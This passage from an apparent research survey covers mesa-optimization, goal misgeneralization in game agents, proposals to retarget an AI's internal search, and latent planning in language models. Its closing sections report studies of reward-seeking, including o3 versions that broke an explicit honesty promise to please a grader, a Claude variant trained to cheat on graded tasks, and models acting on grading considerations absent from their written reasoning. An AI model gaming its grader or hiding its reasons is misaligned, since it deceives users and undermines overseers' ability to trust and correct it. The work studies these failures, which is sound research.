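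To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers changed the activations directly. Using ordinary games, they computed the direction to move a layer's activations to strengthen a given preference in the output, then pushed the activations the opposite way. Weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, and the network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, while pushes in random directions helped far less.

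This is good causal evidence that caution contributes to the forgetting, but it does not isolate the mechanism. The same push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles are designed to have bold solutions, so any change that makes the network play more boldly should help. The push also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved, while it solved 519 it had previously failed. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the network implements the preference.

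They did rule out one explanation, that the training objective favors the cautious move. When they ran the search from Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 matched this training target better than the final output did. Positions like these probably never came up in training. In ordinary games, a move that gives up the queen usually loses, so a habit of avoiding such moves scores well and carries over to the rare positions where it is wrong.

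### Consequences for mesa-optimization

Suppose an inspector examined layer 12 in the example, found the look-ahead, concluded that it was aimed at checkmate and predicted the queen sacrifice. The inspector would have identified the mechanism correctly but predicted the wrong move. An inspector could make the same mistake with a network whose search had an unintended objective. Finding the search and its objective would show what one part of the network promotes, but the network's behaviour would also depend on how much weight later computation gives to that part. The three-part definition requires the system's final action to depend on the search. Leela's case suggests treating this dependence as a matter of degree that can vary from one position to the next.

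An overruled search could still matter for safety. Leela's moves alone would suggest that it cannot find the mate in the example, although the solution is present two layers before the last. A single fixed change to the activations at one layer restored most of the forgotten solutions. Sandmann and colleagues point out that abilities hidden in this way might also surface when a network receives unfamiliar inputs. If heuristics were overruling a search with a harmful objective, that objective might surface in the same way.

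Caution and look-ahead both help Leela win, so the chess results do not show two objectives in conflict. The two lead to different moves because caution reflects what usually worked in training, while look-ahead depends on what can happen next in the current position. The results also do not show that Leela has an explicit mesa-objective, since nobody has found the mechanism that scores one line of play against another within a forward pass. Vendrov's argument that heuristics make better use of a fixed amount of computation fits the importance of the last layers, but Leela also looks ahead within the same 15 layers, so that amount is enough for both.

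Look-ahead also prevails much more often than the forgotten puzzles alone would suggest. Among the puzzles selected for difficulty, the network solved nearly three for every one it forgot. In the general set, the figures on steering imply that it forgot only about 450 of 10,000. The late layers that discard some solutions also find many others, and removing the last layer lowers the network's tournament rating by about 600 points. But in many of the solved puzzles, caution and look-ahead favored the same move. Nobody has counted the positions where they favored different moves and look-ahead prevailed, so we don't know how often each wins such conflicts.

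## Whether the objective can be separated from the search

Unlike Leela, some agents in other games are skilled but have the wrong goal. As Taufeeque and colleagues recount, nobody had an example of a mesa-optimizer in 2019, so researchers instead studied whether a trained agent's goal can differ from its training reward, which they could already test. They soon found that it can. It has been much harder to find out whether such a goal has a definite location inside the network, where someone could replace it.

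### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

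Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer. Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that can't see the coin would bump into it by chance. Even the agents trained without random placement missed the coin less often than such a blind agent would, so "go right and ignore coins" doesn't quite describe what they had learned.

The same group trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another version, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.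 Their training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

The critic, the output that estimates these agents' future reward, can be a misleading guide to their objective. On 950 images from CoinRun, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let agents pass through the end wall. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so someone who took the critic for the objective would have predicted that the agents would stop there, but they continued to the right in all 114 cases.

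### Keys that open nothing

In the keys and chests game, which Barnett suggested in 2019, an agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and spends one key on each chest it opens. It is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

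The agent seems to value a subgoal for its own sake. If collecting keys is its mesa-objective, this is the reverse of instrumental alignment, because collecting keys helps the agent open chests but opening chests doesn't help it collect keys. It had little reason to learn the difference in the training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and compares the true goal with a proxy that rewards keys as well as chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing either goal should collect all the keys, and the proxy only makes it fetch them a little too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy leads to long detours for keys that will never open anything. In the paper's experiments, agents were less prone to this error when training concentrated on high-regret levels, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

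In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe another agent that kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shield destroys a monster that runs into it. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't do this. The 25-step episodes contained the information that apples earn points and shields don't, but an agent could score well without using that information if it always preferred shields.

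### Why a wrong goal does not show search

A search that scored plans by the number of keys they collect would behave like the agent in the keys and chests game. The rules "go towards the nearest key" and "go to a chest if one is close" might produce the same behaviour. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already held, which are shown in the top right corner of the screen. This is some evidence for the rules, because a planner with a correct map of the maze would find no route to the pictures, whereas a rule that responds to the look of a key would send the agent towards them. It isn't conclusive, because a planner with a faulty map could make the same mistake. In CoinRun, the rule "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would account for most of what the agents did.

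Langosco and colleagues say plainly that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization concerns behaviour. It compares two explanations of a path τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

In the first explanation, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R. In the second, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule d for responding to what is in view. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the true reward is low and the agent explanation fits the path better than the device explanation.

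The researchers tried this on paths they generated in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and paths that mostly wandered at random got 0.07. But a script drew the efficient paths, so the test cannot show how a network would produce them. The rival explanation was also weak, because it covered only devices that respond to the type of square directly in front of them and left out richer heuristics that steer by landmarks.

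*Goal Misgeneralization* also uses a definition based on behaviour. In the new situation, the system must behave in a way that fits some other goal while still being capable of the intended task, roughly meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task. One of DeepMind's agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. "Follow the partner" is a goal in this sense even if a simple rule produces the behaviour.

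### Moving the cheese inside the network

Finding where an agent's goal is represented requires looking inside the agent. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process the picture of the maze as a grid. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze.

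When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, and in a few mazes it reached neither. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three was large.

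Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The changes of direction alone don't show this. An agent with one fixed objective could also take nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese if, for example, it valued cheese at 10 and the corner at 6 and discounted both by travel time. But that agent's choices would depend on the number of steps along the corridors, not on the straight-line distance through the walls. Straight-line distance seems to affect the real agent even when the number of steps stays the same, as if seeing cheese nearby triggered the pursuit. This is hard to reconcile with a single objective and a competent search for routes. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of steps.

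A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In eleven of them, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. The researchers copied these eleven channels from one maze into another and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed where the routes split. It changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. When they then set a single number in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze.

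The control was only partial. To measure it, Mini and colleagues took the cheese away, aimed the agent at each square in turn and calculated the average probability per step that it would walk straight there:

$$P(s_t) = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here the aᵢ are the t moves on the direct route to square sₜ, and π gives the probability of each. Averaged over the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the result was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time. Squares near the route to the corner were much easier targets than squares far from it. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's position.

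It is also unclear whether these edits changed the goal. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as it would have with the cheese hidden. Adding the vector instead had no effect. The eleven channels therefore seem to register where the cheese is, so editing them may redirect the agent without changing its goal. An inspector could use such an edit to send the agent to another square, but not to make it seek a gem. Adding a different vector, computed from a maze whose open squares reached further into the corner, strengthened the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency.

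None of this shows how the network gets from a position to a route. The maze agent's target, or at least its record of where the target is, can be replaced, but there is no evidence that the agent compares plans.

### The proposal to retarget the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes replacing the target in a much more capable system. The proposal assumes that training produces a general-purpose search, as Hubinger and colleagues' arguments suggest, and that the system also has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. Engineers with good enough tools would locate both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. In the twelve-square maze, they would find where the corner's coordinates enter the corner search and replace them with the exit's.

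This would remove the inner alignment problem, because the engineers would set the mesa-objective themselves, though they would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected engineers to have to repeat the operation during training, while the search was only partly formed, so that a misaligned system never had time to develop. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express as a target than "human values". He suggested that a system without such a search might not be very dangerous.

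In the comments, Rohin Shah called the proposal an interesting baseline but preferred other approaches, mainly because he doubted that the systems people care about would contain a retargetable search. He considered that assumption a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and thought the arguments for it were fairly weak. Like Vendrov, he also pointed out that search takes a lot of computation. A model might well compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans. If the part that proposes routes has learned to suggest only routes to the corner, the scorer can only choose among those, even after its target is changed to the exit.

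Shah's other reason was that the proposal needs nearly complete understanding of the network, while some alternatives can work with much less. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A debater might still point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens, even if it could show only that certain neurons were active.

### Heuristics made for one goal

Wentworth offered A\* as a search that does not rely on brute force. Shah answered that A\* is worse for the proposal, because anyone who replaces the goal must also replace the estimate that guides the search.

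The twelve-square maze shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose the program's estimate of the steps left is fixed at 7 − x − y, which measures the distance to the top right corner. An engineer changes the stopping test so that the program stops at a1, but doesn't change the estimate. The program still finds a1, but only after examining all eleven other squares, because the old estimate first leads it along the whole top row. With a correct estimate for a1, it examines eight. On a large problem, the program with the old estimate would reach its time limit before finding the goal.

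Wentworth answered that a planner can generate new heuristics or carry old ones over to a new goal, a view he later developed in his account of general-purpose search. Another commenter was unconvinced and gave the example of Stockfish. Its search could in principle aim at anything, but its heuristics are specialised for telling whether a move is likely to win. Those heuristics and its stored endgame solutions would be useless for maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board. Finding equally good heuristics for that goal would probably take a whole new learning process.

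Another commenter replied that the systems that matter most generalise widely, so their methods must already work for many goals. The critic accepted that a general system could pursue a new goal but expected it to do so much less well, just as people are better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. A retargeted system might then lose out to rivals that kept their original goals and the heuristics that go with them. The other commenter expected less competition and thought that a retargeted system could pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough.

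### A search, and a system that calls one

Shah then described two kinds of system that Wentworth might have in mind. The first consists entirely of a search. It turns its input into a description of the world, looks for the plan that scores best on a single built-in goal, and carries out the first step of that plan. The second uses search as a subroutine. Another part of the system works out useful subgoals, turns each into a problem with its own heuristics, and calls the search routine to solve it.

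If a system is itself a search, everything it does follows from one goal, so replacing that goal and any heuristics tied to it redirects the whole system. However, Shah doubted that training would produce such a system with a general search inside. If the goal never changes during training, gradient descent can fill the search with shortcuts that work only for that goal.

In the system that calls a search routine, the routine is easy to redirect, but redirecting it achieves little. Suppose a travel assistant plans a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by asking a route-finder for the leg to Sacramento and then for the next one. Changing "Sacramento" to "Las Vegas" spoils only one leg, because the next call sets a new destination. If the route-finder's target is permanently fixed as Las Vegas, every leg leads there and the assistant can no longer plan trips. The goal of reaching Seattle is set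 in the part of the assistant that formulates the subgoals. Shah concluded that this is the part that would have to be aligned, including how it specifies problems and picks heuristics. On his understanding, such a system isn't a mesa-optimizer, because it is hard to say what its mesa-objective would be.

Wentworth said he was imagining roughly this second system, except that he expected much of the work of forming subgoals to happen inside the search, which calls itself on smaller problems. Engineers should then replace only the goal of the outermost call, Seattle in this example, and leave the search free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted this as a plausible design and withdrew part of his objection, though he wasn't sure where in it the system's concepts would be. He still expected real systems to be closely adapted to the tasks they were trained on, with search playing a minor role.

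The proposal therefore depends on whether the top level is itself a search, with a goal that can be replaced. The top level might instead be a collection of rules that decides which problem to tackle next, like the agent in Barnett's thought experiment that calls a powerful routine for the wrong task. In that case there is no outermost goal to find. People may work this way. Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people can take on all sorts of assignments and figure out how to do them, but he agreed that most people act from habit most of the time. He said a person whose planning had been wired to a single target would be quite different from a normal human.

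### Trying to change an agent's goal

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a direct attempt at retargeting. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. It earns rewards for many achievements, some of which are steps towards others. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table, and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. This makes it at least as likely as any other small agent to keep its current goal in a separate place.

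Probes on the agent's activations accurately predicted its next achievement and the next item it would gather or craft. But probes given only the game's own description of the scene did equally well, because the sensible next step is often obvious from the surroundings and the inventory. Adding the activation probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent a little further, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, and penalising large changes to the weights. Moving only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights, out of 5 million, from a copy back into the original agent made it as good at the new task as the copy. The sets of weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a good deal, and an agent given the weights for two tasks generally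 pursued both.

This is less than Wentworth's proposal requires, because each goal had its own set of weights, learned through further training, and there was no common slot where a new goal could be inserted. The post interprets the weights as strengthening reflexes, so that the agent reacts more readily to coal, for example, without planning how to get it. The post reports no sign of long-range reasoning that could be directed at different goals.

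A test on a language model also failed to change the target. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, steered an agent to a goal. The researchers picked pairs of situations that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and in which the model chose different, correct moves. They copied activations from one situation into the other, one layer at a time, and the move never changed in 456 runs. The model might still represent the goal's position across several layers, so that when one layer is edited, the others could still determine the move.

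The Sokoban network is the agent with the best evidence of planning, and experiments on it have changed its plan but not its goal. Bush and colleagues made their agent take a longer route to the same targets, and the values that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the path channels are values of pushes, not outcomes. The game limits what retargeting such an agent can show, because every level it played had the same goal. To test Wentworth's prediction, researchers would need a planner trained on a game with several possible goals, and they would have to replace one of those goals inside the network without changing the rest of it.

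## Language models: hidden planning and written reasoning

Every level the Sokoban network played had the same goal, whereas a language model may get a new goal with each prompt. A language model can also search either inside a forward pass, where the plan would be visible only in its activations, or by writing out steps, reading them back and revising them. The fixed number of layers limits hidden planning much more than written reasoning.

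### Planning a word ahead

Most earlier studies of hidden planning trained probes to predict a model's later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, consider this test too weak, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable outputs but doesn't need to plan them. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word or concept and this representation has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas", and write "Austin" because of that representation. But it would write "is" before "Austin" even without the representation, so this is probably not backward planning.

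The choice between "a" and "an" is a small test of both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on "accountant", a word the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the largest model did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

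To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate part of each layer using features that mostly stand for one concept each. In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" is active before the model writes the article, and it strengthens other features that favour "an". When the researchers set these planning features to zero, the models got "an" wrong more often. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the model did much better. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models seem to write by default.

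The model seems to choose the article largely through an intermediate step, to fit the noun that follows. A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature happens to push the output towards "an" directly, but when Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, the effect became much weaker. However, they traced only the noun that the model was going to write. "A bookkeeper" would also complete the sentence, and the results don't show the model comparing it with "an accountant".

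Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a second line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models for the same behaviour on 985 first lines and found that the larger ones plan ahead to some extent. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The largest model then ended its second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, it rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

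To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from these redirected second lines and from the original ones, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the redirected lines led up to it no better than the originals. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before a phrase like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with size, but even the 14-billion-weight model rarely plans several words ahead.

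They suspect that ordinary training does little to encourage backward planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and the model can still get "accountant" right. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so this kind of training may reward planning more. The planning they found seems piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, which is some evidence against a single general planner in models of this size.

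### Information the model does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used couplets to find where in the text a model keeps information about the coming rhyme. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the second line's last word much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the word after it. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight words ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

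Ma and Rui then copied activations at the line break from a run with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a wide margin of error. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models almost never switched. They kept reading the rhyme from the last word of the first line, although their activations at the line break also contained it. Judging by the probes alone, one would have concluded that all three models used the line break in the same way.

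In Gemma, replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect. Replacing five together produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples, and a more selective version of the test raised this to 57%.

Even in Gemma, the information at the line break may be only a constraint on the ending, such as "rhymes with fright". The first line already fixes that constraint, so the model could carry it to the line break without having chosen between "night" and "light". Ma and Rui also tested only for forward planning. They didn't check whether the model chooses the words before the rhyme to lead up to it.

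### Alternatives without a comparison

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looked directly for alternatives. The researchers trained small transformers on several tasks, compressed the activations into a limited set of codes, and measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another.

How far ahead the models looked depended on the task. In an artificial language with mostly local rules, the activations before the first new word contained only about a fifth as much information about the model's state ten words later as about its immediate choice. In a path-finding task, there was no such decline. On paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the activations contained more information about the second node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards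 from the goal.

Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For problems the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much its activations H before the answer revealed about the correct path it did not take and about the decoy:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{I(H;\ \text{unused correct path})}{I(H;\ \text{decoy})}$$

| Paths | Training | Ratio | Problems solved |
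|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Several future tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Several future tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above one, so the models keep information about a solution they do not use. This is closer to a space of options than anything in the other two studies. However, a transformer that merges sets of reachable nodes would also register both correct paths, without ranking them. Because the two paths are equally long and equally correct, the experiment cannot show the model choosing the better one. None of the three studies shows a language model comparing candidates within a forward pass.

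### Search in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, candidates and comparisons can appear in the text. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player might have to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 by arithmetic to reach 32. A solver might begin with 30 × 3 = 90, see that 25 and 4 cannot bring 90 down to 32, and go back. It might then notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and try to make 8 from the other three numbers, which works because 30 − 25 + 3 = 8.

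Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, identify four behaviours in such text: verification (rejecting 90), backtracking (returning to the start), backward chaining (working from 32 back to 8 × 4) and subgoal setting (aiming for 8). Together they come close to search with subgoal evaluation, since the solver proposes an intermediate result, judges it and changes its approach.

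Gandhi and colleagues wanted to know why some models improve much more than others under reinforcement learning. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown in the same way. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama. Its rapid improvement coincided with an increase in verification and backtracking.

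To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the researchers trained Llama on examples of them written by another model, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at about 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. Examples that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. This is good evidence that a model needs some habits of search before this kind of training can improve them.

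Llama also matched Qwen after further training on mathematical web pages selected for showing the four behaviours. A model can therefore learn the parts of a search from people's writing, much as Hubinger and colleagues expected of networks that predict people. The Sokoban network's planning had a different origin, since that network had no examples of planning to copy.

When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Later in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. Countdown's small size may explain these changes. Four numbers allow at most 7,680 expressions that use all of them (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing brackets), and many of those are equivalent, so subgoals save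 less effort than in a long proof. Even in Countdown, subgoal setting persisted when the starting examples combined it only with backtracking.

*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) notes that several later studies use the same categories. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) counts three of the four. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) defines the categories more narrowly than Gandhi and colleagues do. It limits subgoal setting to announcing an intermediate target before working on it, and verification to checking a result the model has already computed. Neither category covers judging how promising a subgoal is before pursuing it, as A\* does when it scores a square. A model could therefore show both behaviours often while picking its subgoals by habit and checking them only afterwards.

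### Whether the written steps determine the answer

Written search matters for behaviour only if the model acts on it. On a problem too long for one forward pass, the model has to store intermediate results in the text, so at least some of the text must affect the answer. On an easier problem, a model can settle on the answer internally and then write reasoning that leads to it. Hanna and Ameisen mention examples of this from Anthropic's earlier work on Claude.

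Evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it chooses its actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two versions wrote about what their grader would reward in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at satisfying the grader in 39–42%. Each version therefore took such an action without writing about what the grader would reward in at least 7% of transcripts.

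Højmark and colleagues also cite findings about the internal workings of Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so a consideration it had not written down was affecting what it did.

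Written reasoning is still relevant despite these results. In some of the o3 experiments, the model often stated its choice in its reasoning before making it. None of these experiments included a more direct test, which is to change a single written step and see whether the answer changes.

### The dispute over reasoning models

Rohin Shah doubted that advanced systems would contain a retargetable search, partly because search takes much more computation than heuristics. OpenAI later introduced its o-series models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. An online commenter called Shah's claim ironic in retrospect, since these models seemed to use a lot of computation on search, both in training and in use.

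Shah stood by the claim. He considered it obvious that models would get better results by thinking for longer, and had long expected the first powerful AI systems to be expensive to run. A mesa-optimizer in the strong sense would also need an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal, and was uncertain whether later superintelligent systems would.

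The commenter replied that the argument about compute applies to generating many candidates and discarding most of them, not to the constraint-by-constraint planning that Wentworth had in mind. But the o-series appeared to generate and discard candidates, and to be easy to retarget. Its evaluator might be the model's own judgement of whether an attempt meets the prompt, or an external program that checks proofs, and either is easy to replace. Shah agreed that changing the prompt or the evaluator would redirect such systems in the near future, but said the same was true of any chatbot. He argued that if this were still enough for a superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. Plans such as retargeting the search assume that there is a problem to solve, for example that a system might scheme against its developers.

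Reasoning models refute the broad claim that search takes too much computation for AI systems to use, but not Vendrov's argument, which concerned a fixed amount of computation inside the network. Shah's main doubt also remains unresolved, because a model can write down and compare many candidates without one lasting objective guiding all its comparisons.

### Grader approval as an objective

In reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, a grader, usually an automated program, scores each attempt. A model may learn to do what its users want or whatever the grader rewards. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat to get them.

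Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more narrowly, as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards through good coding habits, without any such beliefs, is not reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeker and a model that serves the user behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

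Stating a new preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may recognise a test and adjust its answer. Instead, Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, that described what the grader rewarded. Early trials revealed another problem. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too. The final method therefore sets the grader against another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a certain feature and the other authority prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share p of the first copy's work and a share q of the second's, the measure is the difference in log odds:

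$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader, rather than leadership, favored finishing tasks therefore roughly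 doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one.

The late versions also followed the grader on coding style more than the early versions did, on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the trend varied between sets. Preferences between the other authorities changed little. Separately, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

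The method resembles moving the exit in the twelve-square maze. If behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, pleasing the grader is at least part of the behavioural objective. Like the maze test, the method does not show whether the model compares plans, since a learned habit of writing whatever graders like would also respond to the new belief. It also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Hubinger and colleagues would call the second model instrumentally aligned with its grader.

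Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular type of situation. An experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* supports this. Anthropic's Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat on many kinds of graded task. On alignment tests with no sign of grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It complied when the researchers added a prompt saying that its answer would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. This looks more like Barnett's agent, in which outer rules classify the situation and select what to pursue, than like an agent with one objective that governs everything.

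The o3 result may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the different results do not show which feature of o3's training caused the effect.

### Variety of training and reward-seeking

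A trait does not have to cause a high reward to spread during reinforcement learning. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, shows why:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and w is how much training reinforces that attempt. The first term is selection, which is positive whenever the trait and reinforcement tend to occur together. The second term covers changes in the trait itself. If half of a model's attempts mention the grader, and training gives those attempts a weight of 1.1 and the rest 0.9, selection alone raises the share that mention the grader from 50% to 55%.

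*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model as it learned to solve school math problems. The equation accounted well for how these features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with which direction selection moved it, though the size and course of the change differed between features.

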